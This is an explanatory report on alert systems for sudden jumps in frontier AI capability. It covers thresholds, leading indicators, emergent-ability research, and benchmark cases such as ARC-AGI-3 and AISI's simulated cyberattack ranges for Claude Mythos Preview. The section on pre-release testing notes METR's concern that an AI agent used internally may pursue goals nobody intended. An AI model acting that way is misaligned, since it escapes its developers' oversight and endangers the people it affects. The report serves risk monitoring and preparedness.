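# Leading indicators and tiered responses for sudden jumps in AI capability

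## The parts of an alert system for AI capability

An alert system for AI capability links regular measurements of what AI systems can do to actions that a company or government has chosen in advance. It has the same parts as the early warning systems that disaster managers use for floods and storms. The glossary entry *early warning system*, from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), lists four: knowledge of the risk, monitoring and forecasting of the hazard, warnings from an official source, and people who are prepared to respond. A failure in any one part can cause the whole system to fail.

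This report concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A general-purpose model can write, program, translate and answer scientific questions, whereas older AI systems each did one job. Governments and companies preparing for these models face what the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, calls the "evidence dilemma". If they act before the evidence is in, they may choose useless or harmful measures, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people exposed. An alert system splits this decision in two. While they still have time to think, people decide what they will do and which indicator reading will trigger it. Later, they only have to check the indicator and carry out the plan if it has reached that reading.

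### A river gauge above a town

A small town has a river gauge upstream. Water that passes the gauge reaches the town six hours later, at the same height. The town owns a movable flood barrier, which its crew needs eight hours to put up.

A gauge measures the height of the water above a fixed zero point. The US National Weather Service manual *Definitions and General Terminology* (2019) names the two heights that matter most for the town. Flood stage, which is 8 feet in this town, is the height at which rising water begins to affect lives, property or commerce. Action stage, which is 6 feet, is the height at which people start to prepare for a possible flood.

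Suppose the river takes four hours to rise from 6 feet to 8. If the crew starts work when the gauge reads 8 feet, it has six hours for an eight-hour job, so the water arrives before it finishes. If it starts at 6 feet, it has ten hours. Those ten hours are the lead time, which is the time between a warning and the event it warns of. Some of the lead time is always lost before work starts. If the duty officer reads the gauge once an hour and then needs half an hour to reach the crew, only eight and a half hours may be left, which is just enough for the job.

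If a cloudburst in the hills instead raises the river from 6 feet to 8 in half an hour, the lead time shrinks to six and a half hours, and the barrier is unfinished when the flood comes, even though the gauge worked and everyone followed the plan. The counterpart in AI is a capability jump, a change in what AI systems can do that is large relative to the earlier trend and to the time available to respond.

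In an alert system for AI, the critical threshold corresponds to flood stage. It is the capability level at which stated safeguards must already be in place. The warning threshold corresponds to action stage and is set lower to leave time to prepare. For example, the critical threshold might be the ability to give a person with little training real help in making a biological weapon, and the safeguards might be filters on the model's answers and stronger protection against theft of the model. The warning threshold would then be a lesser biology skill that models have tended to show first.

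### From signal to stand-down

The town's plan fits in a small table. The marks at 8, 15 and 24 feet follow a sample gauge in the Weather Service's manual; the rest is invented.

| Reading at the gauge | Alert level | Action | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 feet (action stage) | 1 | Put up the flood barrier | Town engineer |
| 8 feet (flood stage) | 2 | Close the river road | Police |
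| 15 feet (moderate flooding) | 3 | Evacuate the streets beside the river | Fire service |
| 24 feet (major flooding) | 4 | Evacuate the lower town | Mayor |

The chain begins with a signal, which is anything measurable that helps the town predict a flood. Here it is the height of the water at one point, which stands in for much that nobody measures. In Alaska, where gauges are sparse, the National Weather Service uses a single gauge as an index for a whole river basin, and even for similar streams nearby. AI tests similarly use a few hundred tasks to stand in for everything a model might do.

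When the signal crosses a threshold, the town moves to a new alert level, one of several ordered states, each with its own entry criteria. These criteria can include forecasts as well as current conditions. On one National Weather Service threat scale, the level rises when flooding of a given severity is under way or when forecasters expect it within the first day. An AI developer could likewise enter a level because its current model has passed a test or because it expects the next model to pass.

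Each level has a pre-set response, which is an action written down before the signal comes, with a named person or body responsible for it. Early responses often take little effort. An archived page of the National Weather Service's *Weather Forecast Office (WFO) Hydrologic Products* gives examples for a stage below flood stage, such as warning livestock owners and moving equipment off the lowest ground. A response at this stage takes a few hours of work and is easy to undo. Evacuating the lower town is at the top of the table because it takes much more work and is hard to undo.

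Stand-down is the lowering of an alert level, together with the criteria for it. The town might require the river to stay below 6 feet for twelve hours before the crew removes the barrier. Without such a rule, the crew would have to keep removing and rebuilding the barrier whenever the river hovered around the mark. The criteria need more thought in AI, because a model's abilities don't recede on their own as a river does. A developer might stand down when a better test shows that the model falls short of the threshold, or when new safeguards have proved effective.

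The chain can fail in two ways. If the river reaches 6 feet and then drops, the crew has built the barrier unnecessarily. This is a false alarm, a warning that no event follows. The chain can also produce a missed alarm, an event that no warning preceded, because a flood may arrive without warning if rain falls between the gauge and the town or the gauge breaks. Lowering the first mark from 6 feet to 5 would give the town more time but also cause more false alarms.

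The choice of signal matters as much as the choice of mark. The upstream gauge is a leading indicator, a measurable signal that changes before the thing it warns of is present. The number of flooded cellars is a lagging indicator because it rises only once the water is in the town. Lagging indicators are usually more certain because they measure the flood's effects directly. They help with repairs and with the next plan, but they leave no time to build a barrier. The town could get more hours of warning by measuring rainfall in the hills, but more of those warnings would be false because much of the rain soaks into the ground.

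Whether a signal leads or lags depends on the event in question. Flooded cellars are a lagging indicator for the town they are in, but a leading one for the next town downstream. A high score for a finished AI model comes before criminals can misuse the model through a public website, but after the company's own staff could have started using it. This order follows from how models are developed.

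### How a frontier model comes about

A frontier model is a very large network of simple calculations. Its behaviour depends on numbers called weights, which set the strength of the network's connections. Training means adjusting these weights. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computer chips can run the model.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a developer first collects and cleans an enormous amount of text, images and other data. The developer then pretrains a model on billions or trillions of examples, from which the model learns general knowledge. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has a lot of general knowledge but is not yet very useful as an assistant.

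In the next phase, post-training, the developer refines the base model for its intended work. An important technique is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and the training process rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Sometimes the reward is based on human judgement. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer, so the model can practise on huge numbers of problems without a person marking each one. Developers typically alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results.

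The developer then builds the model into a usable system. ChatGPT, for instance, is a system that combines models such as GPT-5 with a chat window, web access and filters. Developers also add scaffolding, which is software around the model that lets it plan, use tools and remember what it has done. A model that uses scaffolding to pursue a goal with little human help is an AI agent. Good scaffolding can improve what a model achieves without changing its weights.

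Internal deployment is a company's use of its own model, often before release and possibly before the public has heard of it. Staff may have the model write code, analyse experiments or help train its successor. The company releases the model when it gives outsiders access, either through its own servers or by publishing the weights for anyone to download. It cannot recall weights once they are published. If the model runs on the company's servers, the company keeps changing it after release by fine-tuning it and connecting it to new tools.

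A developer can test a model during training by saving a copy of the unfinished model, known as a checkpoint. It can test again after pretraining, before staff use the model widely, before release, and at intervals afterwards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, compares published policies, which typically call for tests during training, before deployment and after it. Checkpoint tests give the earliest but roughest measurement. The later training and the scaffolding are still missing, so the score may understate what the finished system will do.

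### What the measurements are

The most common instrument is the benchmark, a standard test with a fixed set of tasks that can be given to different models. Benchmarks are cheap to repeat, and their scores are easy to compare. But they become less useful once the best models get nearly everything right, because the score can then hardly rise further, however much the models improve.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when someone tries to get the most out of it. Testers may write better instructions, supply tools, train the model further on the task, or use a version without the usual refusals, because someone determined to misuse the model would do the same. A low score after a careless attempt is weak evidence that the model lacks the capability. Even a careful attempt establishes only a minimum for what the model can do, since somebody may find a better method later.

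Each of these tests needs a test harness, the software that presents the tasks, gives the model its tools, limits its effort and records the results. Changing the harness can change a model's score even if the model stays the same. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, therefore keeps the settings for its own tests consistent across models and documents them.

A capability index combines many benchmarks into one score per model. The Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, draws on 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates how hard each benchmark is from the results of models that have taken several of them, and a model earns a higher score by doing well on the harder ones. This allows comparisons between models released years apart, even when the older benchmarks have become too easy to distinguish newer models. The scale is arbitrary, set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130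 and GPT-5 scores 150. A ten-point rise therefore means nothing on its own, but if scores start to rise faster over time, progress has sped up. Research acceleration is how many times faster AI progress is than it was at an earlier rate. It doesn't measure how much of the speed-up is due to AI doing research.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which measures a model's capability by the length of task it can complete with a 50% chance of success. A task's length is the time a skilled human takes to complete it. To find the time horizon, testers time human experts on each task and have the model attempt the same tasks. They then fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time, and find the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. A stricter version uses 80%.

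METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the task, not how long a model can work alone, and that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the figure does not carry over to all office work. One evaluation typically takes METR at least one to two weeks, which shortens the lead time in an alert system, as the duty officer's hourly reading does.

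A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking capability thresholds to safeguards. It usually takes an if-then form, in which the company commits to having a specified safeguard in place if a model has a certain capability. By METR's count, twelve companies had published one by December 2025.

### Why a test of the finished model can come too late

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) explains why testing just before release, which is enough for many products, such as cars, is not enough for frontier models. Thieves can steal the weights from the company's computers, and employees can misuse a model that the public has never seen. An AI agent at work inside the company may pursue goals that nobody intended, and this could happen even during training. A test just before release comes too late to prevent harm from earlier internal use.

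Safeguards also take time to build, sometimes months. Suppose a developer finishes training a model on 1 March, and its staff start using it the next day. On 15 March, after two weeks of testing, evaluators report that the model has crossed a critical threshold. The safeguard for that threshold takes three months to build, so it won't be ready until mid-June. The developer must either take the model away from its staff or let them use it for three months without the protection its own policy calls for.

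METR points out that withdrawing a model ends the risks from its use, but someone can still steal the weights. The test in March was accurate, but it detected the capability only after there were weights to steal.

Suppose instead that a checkpoint, or the company's previous model, had crossed a warning threshold on 1 December. The company could have started work on the safeguard that day and finished it when training ended. But the warning would have been less certain, because the new model might have turned out weaker than expected. In that case, the company would have spent three months on a safeguard it did not yet need.

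Testing before release is still useful, and METR would keep it. METR also asks developers to forecast their next models' capabilities and to secure their current models' weights before building a more powerful one. At a minimum, it wants them to test for dangerous capabilities before a model is widely used inside the company.

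## What counts as a sudden jump

How much warning anyone can get depends on the kind of change coming. At least five kinds can make AI look far more capable than it did a few months earlier. Outsiders may see the same rise in scores each time, but the early signs of each kind would appear in a different place.

### Five changes that look alike

A true break in the trend is a single advance that brings far more progress than the earlier rate would have in the same time. A new training method could cause one. Forecasters can't predict it from past scores, because those reflect only the old methods. Tests on small trial models or on checkpoints may detect it, but only after researchers have found the method, so the warning time is short.

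A capability can also improve smoothly and still cross a level at which it becomes useful or dangerous, as a steadily rising river reaches flood stage. A leading indicator works well in this case, as long as somebody measures the steadily rising quantity and knows roughly where that level is.

A lasting change in the rate of progress is hard to recognise at first because it looks like one unusually good result. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), AI Impacts' study of technological history, gives an example from superconductors, which carry current without resistance. The highest temperature at which any known material was a superconductor had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year. After a new material set a record in 1987, it rose by 5.7 kelvin a year. Nobody could have told from that one record whether the old pace would resume. In AI, the inputs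 to progress, such as spending on chips, may change before the scores do, but it takes several more models to confirm a new pace.

A better harness or more computation per task can raise the score of an unchanged model. A developer can often foresee this gain by trying both on its existing models, but tests during training may miss it entirely.

Late disclosure causes a jump only in what the public knows. Suppose a company finishes a model in January, lets its staff use it, and announces it in June. The company's test results could have given outsiders five months' warning, but only if the company had shared them. The delay makes the improvement over the previous public model look bigger, but it can't lift the new model above the trend. On a chart arranged by release date, the five-month delay would, if anything, make the model look behind the trend.

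### Fifty steps in a row

Smooth progress turns into a sudden change most easily when a task has many steps and a single mistake ruins it. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, it completes a 50-step task with probability *p*^50. Raising its accuracy per step from 90% to 98% therefore raises its success rate on the whole task from about 1 in 200 to more than 1 in 3.

| Accuracy per step | Success on a 50-step task | Task length at which success falls to half |
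|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 7 steps |
| 92% | 1.5% | 8 steps |
| 94% | 4.5% | 11 steps |
| 96% | 13% | 17 steps |
| 98% | 36% | 34 steps |

Each row adds the same two points of accuracy per step, but the last two points raise the success rate on the whole task by more than all the earlier points combined. The right-hand column comes from a formula that Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derive in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. If *p* is the accuracy per step and *s* is the success rate a user wants, the longest task the model can manage is about ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps. As *p* approaches 1, ln(*p*) approaches zero, so the length rises steeply.

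Testing single steps can reveal progress that testing whole tasks misses. If a model gets each step of a 50-step task right 90% of the time, 100 attempts at the whole task would produce no successes about six times in ten. Testers might then conclude that the model can't do the task, when a test of single steps would have shown them how close it was.

The formula assumes that accuracy stays the same from the first step to the last and that the model never corrects its own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a very simple task. They gave models a list of words, each with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, was nearly perfect on the first turn. At a constant 99% accuracy, its success rate would have taken 69 turns to fall to half, but it fell below half within 15. When the researchers planted wrong totals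 in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes. Models that reason at length before answering did not have this weakness, and GPT-5 in that mode could carry out more than 2,100 steps in one go. Single-step accuracy is therefore a useful leading indicator, but a forecaster who uses the formula to predict when a model will manage the whole task may be badly wrong.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

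Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether large language models gain abilities abruptly as they grow. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) traces the argument. In one early example, adding three-digit numbers, a model with 6 billion weights got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues gave the usual definition, under which an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it, larger ones have it, and nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the smaller ones. They listed 137 examples.

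Wei and colleagues already suspected that the scoring was partly responsible for the jumps. In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues argued that measurement explained them entirely. Exact scoring gives no credit for a nearly correct answer, so a four-digit sum counts only if all four digits are right. A model with a 50% chance of getting each digit right would score 6%, and one with a 90% chance would score 66%. This is the same calculation as the 50-step one, with four steps instead. When Schaeffer and colleagues instead measured how much of each answer needed correcting, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly. They also argued that tests with too few questions make a small success rate look like zero.

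Berti and colleagues doubt that sudden jumps are only a product of all-or-nothing scoring. If the right answer is 9724 and a model gives 2724, partial scoring counts one wrong digit, although the answer is off by 7,000. They also point to tasks, such as translation from French, where the jump remains under smoother scoring. Their objection to partial credit is especially important for safety. If a dangerous task succeeds only when every step works, all-or-nothing scoring measures what matters, and a jump in that score is a real change for everyone affected. Partial scores are still useful to forecasters because they start to rise earlier.

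Experiments since then have shifted the argument from scoring to random variation between training runs. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their random starting point and the order of their data, and tested them on adding numbers longer than any in the training data. At many sizes the results formed two clusters, with some models good at the task and others very bad. As size increased, the share of good models grew steadily, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. The two clusters remained under continuous scoring, so the scoring rule alone had not produced them. Some runs also succeeded at sizes well below the one where most did.

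A developer usually trains only one model at the largest size, so it sees only one of the outcomes that chance could produce. Many small runs could show that the odds of an ability are rising, but not whether the next big model will have it. The evidence comes mostly from toy models, since nobody can afford to train hundreds of large ones. The researchers also reset part of an existing language model 80 times, retraining it each time, and found the same split on a multiple-choice test.

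Chance also affects when an ability appears during training. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied models with 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten training runs at each size. A model failed at a simple task, such as continuing a repeated sequence, then mastered it between one checkpoint and the next. The timing varied from run to run, although larger models mastered tasks earlier on average. The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention, the mechanism that picks out which earlier words matter for the next one. When the researchers copied the new attention patterns into the previous checkpoint, it gained much of the ability. If large models behave the same way, a test that doesn't find an ability at one checkpoint gives limited reassurance about the next.

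Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Sun and Wang looked at more than 5,700 models on twelve benchmarks and found smooth change, with none of the classic sharp transitions. This can be consistent with the two clusters, because an average over thousands of models can rise gradually even if each model either has an ability or lacks it.

Forecasters have also found a way to extract a trend from models that score zero. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, show a small model part of a worked solution and see whether it can finish the job. With enough help, even weak models get some answers right. More help has much the same effect as a larger model, so one formula can cover both:

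accuracy = *L* + (*A* − *L*) × σ(*b*₁*C* + *b*₂*H* + *b*₃)

*C* is the model's size or training computation on a logarithmic scale, and *H* is the amount of help. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, while *L* and *A* set the lowest and highest accuracy. The full version adds a floor, so that accuracy can stay flat before it starts to rise. The researchers fit the curve to small models at every level of help, then used it to predict the accuracy of a large model with no help. One version of the method mixes in a stronger model's predictions. In one series of models, the researchers used this version to forecast accuracy on school mathematics problems for a model with a thousand times the training computation. The forecast was within 3 percentage points of the actual 25.9%, while the standard method's was 13 points too low. Across all their tests, the median error fell from 21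 points to 4.3.

This is the most encouraging result in the dispute for a warning system, but the tests covered only mathematics and exam questions, and the method needs a worked solution or a stronger model to supply the help. To forecast a dangerous skill that no model yet has, testers would often need the worked solution and would have to keep it secure. In early 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still described researchers as divided over how unpredictable such leaps are. One of its examples, a leap in adding large numbers, came from a new way of using models, prompting them to work step by step. No forecast based on model size alone would have included that gain.

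### ARC-AGI-3, March to September 2026

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and they score higher the fewer actions they need compared with people. People can solve all the games. When ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026, the best frontier model scored about 0.5%, according to the organisation's paper on it. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on another one, the Provider Adapter (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). Buntz (2026) also reported both figures on 3 September, in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*.

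The gap between the two September scores is a harness gain. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories to fit the context window. At maximum reasoning effort, Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness and 98.6% on the Provider Adapter. Effort made a large difference on the Standard harness, where Astra scored 17.5% at low effort, but very little on the Provider Adapter, where it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting.

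Outsiders could have predicted this. On 29 July OpenAI published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), about its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed long histories, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in making its own models look good, but ARC Prize's later tests of Astra showed a large gain from the same two settings.

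Many people nevertheless compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's official 7.8%. The news site TNW made the same comparison, then corrected it in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The difference between the two scores includes a gain from the harness as well as a gain from the model, so it overstates the progress between the models.

The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% is harder to classify. It happened in steps, with Sol scoring 7.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scoring 30.2% in July, according to ARC Prize. Sol's result with the other settings also shows that models were more capable than their official scores suggested. Some of Astra's gain may have come from better note-taking, which matters most when a harness discards everything else. ARC Prize describes Astra's notes as precise and dense.

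It also noticed that frontier models tend either to miss how a game works or, once they understand it, to play about as efficiently as people do. That would fit smooth progress that crosses a threshold in one game after another. Six months of scores that began near zero are too short a record to establish a trend, let alone a break in one, though ARC Prize may be right to call Astra a "step-function change". An alert system that relied on the official score would have had almost no useful information in March. A second harness would have given it a better reading by July.

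### Claude Mythos Preview

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated company networks. One test is a 32-step simulated attack that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to finish it. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI reports that the model finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

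An increase from 16 steps to 22 is large but not extraordinary. People noticed the change from never finishing to finishing three times in ten, which is the sort of change to expect from the 50-step arithmetic. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a 30% success rate would correspond to about 96% accuracy per step, and 60% to about 98%. Real steps differ in difficulty, so these figures are only illustrative. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts. That checkpoint also finished a second range, which no model had managed before. AISI's average step count was a better leading indicator than the completion rate, because it had been rising before any model reached the end. The ranges have no active defenders, so success there doesn't show that a model could break into a well-protected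 network.

AISI tracks the longer-term trend with a set of shorter cyber tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of tasks the best models could complete 80% of the time was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, and leaving out any single model kept that estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Over a year, the slower pace multiplies task length by nearly three and the faster one by nearly six. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. AISI considers it unclear whether they mark a new, faster trend or an isolated break.

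AISI's test was also nearing the limit of what it could measure. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time, even though AISI caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. Without the cap, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The cap keeps results comparable over the years, but it understates what an attacker using more tokens could get from the same model. On the ranges, where AISI allows 100 million tokens, performance was still improving at the limit.

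Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview's score was roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The benchmarks mostly measure whether a model can turn a known software weakness into a working attack. Epoch AI is less sure about a jump in finding new weaknesses. The number of serious weaknesses found at 21 organisations in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 baseline, but Anthropic was offering up to $100 million in free use of its models for this work, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with a similar budget. Part of the apparent jump may therefore come from extra computation.

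Late disclosure had a smaller role. Some outside testers had used an early internal checkpoint that was about as good as GPT-5.5 at cyber tasks, and concluded that the fuss was exaggerated. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. The two camps were describing different versions of the model, and only Anthropic could have seen it improve from one to the other.

Mythos Preview looked less remarkable on general measures. The analyst Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, cites outside estimates that put it near the trend on Epoch AI's general capability index. Those estimates are converted from Anthropic's figures, so they are not an independent check. Anthropic's own version of the index showed six months of progress in two months. Todd's best guess is that this version includes more programming and other work for AI agents. He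 thinks the jump was most likely either a fluke, with Anthropic catching up after a slow period, or the result of an unusually large increase in training computation. He thinks Anthropic's AI sped up the company's research too little to explain it.

If these estimates are right, an alarm based on a single general index would not have gone off while cyber skills moved seven months ahead, because cyber tasks are only a small part of the average. An alert system for cyberattacks needs a separate measure of cyber skills, with tasks long enough that the next model doesn't finish them all.

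### How often other technologies have jumped

A study of 38 trends by AI Impacts gives some evidence of how likely a true break in a trend is. It measured the size of past jumps in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a record stood at 600 and had been rising by 2 a year, a leap to 800 five years later would contain 100 years of progress in 5, which makes a discontinuity of 95 years. Twenty of the trends had a jump of at least ten years, and 15 had one of at least a hundred. In 12 trends, or 32%, a jump of at least a hundred years was also clearly outside any plausible continuation of the past trend. Ten events caused these jumps. One was the development of nuclear weapons, which brought roughly 7,000 years of progress in the energy released per weight of explosive.

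These shares are much too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts chose cases that somebody thought looked discontinuous, so AI Impacts treats them as a loose upper bound. A second count, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found a big discontinuity in 12 of 50 technologies. It estimates that perhaps 4 of the 50 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, and says even that may be too high.

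The kind of measure also matters. AI Impacts found jumps equal to at least a century of progress at the previous rate in 11 of 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as a ship's size. It found none in the 6 trends that tracked something closer to the product's purpose, such as how much cotton a machine cleans per day. The samples are small, but they suggest caution in interpreting a sudden jump on a single AI benchmark.

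These figures are a reasonable starting point for estimating the chance of a very large break in AI. AI Impacts puts the default chance of such a break quite low. It is not convinced by the arguments that human-level AI would be an exception, but it does not rule them out.

The figures are of little use for the shorter warnings that concern an alert system. AI Impacts looked for jumps of ten years or more. Mythos Preview's seven-month lead on the cyber index would not count, yet it is longer than the three months a developer might need to build a safeguard. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that turned the field towards today's methods in 2012, did not count either, and AI Impacts had only two earlier years of competition results to compare it with.

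The base rate also doesn't cover smooth progress that crosses a threshold. Between 1984 and 2018, the rating of the best chess program never jumped by as much as ten years of progress, but during those years chess programs went from losing to the world's best players to beating all of them.

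## Signals that appear before a model is finished

Anyone who charted the ratings of chess programs in the 1980s could have made a fair guess at when they would catch up with the world champion. Frontier AI has no single rating with such a long and steady record, so forecasters combine weaker signals. Some, such as a company's chip orders, appear years before a model exists, while others can be measured only once the model is partly trained. The early signals leave more time to prepare but reveal much less about what the model will be able to do.

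### Chips, data centres and computation

Before a company can train a frontier model, it needs chips and a building with enough electricity to run them. Outsiders can often follow these preparations a year or more ahead, through chip makers' sales figures, planning applications and satellite pictures of building sites.

The number of chips limits how much computation a training run can use. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic:

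training computation = chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds of training

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. If they run at 40% of that speed for 90 days, they perform about 3 × 10^26 operations. An outsider who knows the number of chips can therefore estimate the largest training run the company could finish in three months, but not how much of its capacity the company will use for a single run. According to media reports cited in Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, most of OpenAI's computation in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs or answering users.

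For years, training computation looked like a good signal of capability. Each new GPT model was roughly a hundred times larger than the last. On that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* But it probably used less computation than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, and still did better at many useful tasks, such as coding and search.

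Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains how better post-training could reduce the computation needed to train a model. Developers used to spend about a hundred times more computation on pretraining than on post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found much more productive ways to post-train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer who would once have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could now get the same performance with $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate and varies by benchmark.

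An alarm based on training computation would have missed this change, because most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times as much as it did. It would also have produced false alarms. The largest training runs were growing fivefold a year, but some of the resulting models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly beat smaller rivals.

Algorithmic efficiency is how much performance a developer gets from a given amount of computation. It would be a better signal than computation alone if outsiders could see it in time. A developer notices a gain when its small experiments start to work, but outsiders usually have to wait until they can compare finished models, so for them it is a lagging indicator.

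Figures on inputs such as computation can suggest when a cheap source of progress will run out. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training computation tenfold every four months. If it started at a hundredth of pretraining computation, it would match pretraining in eight months, and every further increase would then be expensive. Epoch AI therefore expected in September 2025 that this growth could not last much more than a year.

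Someone who watches only training computation may miss a speed-up in AI progress. In November 2026 METR reported that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as "confident" that faster growth in training computation was not the cause.

### Maps of what has to come first

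In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) call a milestone in AI research a "canary" if many other milestones depend on it. Progress towards a canary would be a warning that progress on the others may follow. The name comes from the canaries that coal miners once took underground because bad air affected the birds before it affected people.

Their method starts with an event that people want warning of. The organisers interview experts from different fields about what is preventing it. A machine-learning researcher describes the limits of the methods she uses, while a psychologist describes human capacities that machines lack. The organisers then turn each limitation into a milestone.

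Next, the experts draw arrows between the milestones. An arrow from A to B means that progress on A would allow further progress on B. If the group can't agree, it votes. Finally, the experts look for canaries, which are milestones with unusually many outgoing arrows and bottlenecks that block the only path to something important.

Cremer and Whittlestone partially tested the method in *Canaries in Technology Mines*. They chose high-level machine intelligence as the event, defined as AI that matches an average adult on the mental abilities that economically relevant tasks require. They interviewed 25 experts, 14 from machine learning and computer science and the rest from fields such as psychology, philosophy and neuroscience. Among other questions, they asked what deep learning, the technique behind today's models, would never be able to do. The answers yielded more than 30 milestones, including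 common sense, causal reasoning and reading comprehension.

One of the canaries on their map was flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge in a form that a system can find, reuse and update. An arrow leads to it from compact representations, because a system can't store everything it sees in full detail. Five arrows lead out of it:

- to reinterpreting old data, which means finding and changing what the system stored earlier
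- to learning from data that keep changing
- to learning continuously
- to acting where rewards come long after the actions that earned them, which requires a memory of those actions
- to reasoning by analogy, which compares new observations with earlier ones

The other canary was symbol-like representation, the ability to break what a system perceives into separate, reusable concepts. The 2021 version of the map added a third, the ability to reason about things that can't be seen, such as another person's intentions.

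The method also suits narrower events, such as election manipulation. Cremer and Whittlestone would interview the people who run online political campaigns. If the campaigners said voters stop replying once they notice they are talking to a bot, language experts would map the skills a more convincing bot needs.

Cremer and Whittlestone drew the arrows in their example map themselves instead of bringing experts together, and they call it one of many possible maps. It has no dates, so it can't show how much time would pass between a canary and the event. They warn that in some cases progress after a canary could be very rapid. They would rather watch a few canaries too many than miss an important one, but they also worry that a good map could show developers what to work on next.

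The map shows grammar and mathematical reasoning as dependent on symbol-like representation. But language models have since become good at both, largely through bigger training runs and more practice, without researchers first solving symbol-like representation as a separate problem. The models may have developed something like it internally, but there was no agreed test for it, so nobody could have used it as a warning. The method is probably most useful for narrow events, where experts know the obstacles well and can measure progress on each one.

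### Small models as a guide to large ones

Developers can measure small models directly and use them to predict the behaviour of a larger one. The basic tool is a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's size or training computation to its performance. A simple version is

loss = *floor* + *a* × *C*^(−*b*)

*C* is the training computation, and the loss measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. Researchers find *a*, *b* and the floor by training a series of small models. If *b* were 0.05, ten times the computation would remove about 11% of the loss above the floor.

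A model's loss is highly predictable, but it doesn't show directly whether the model can write a working program. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's abilities from models trained with a thousandth of the computation, but only abilities the smaller models already had to some degree.

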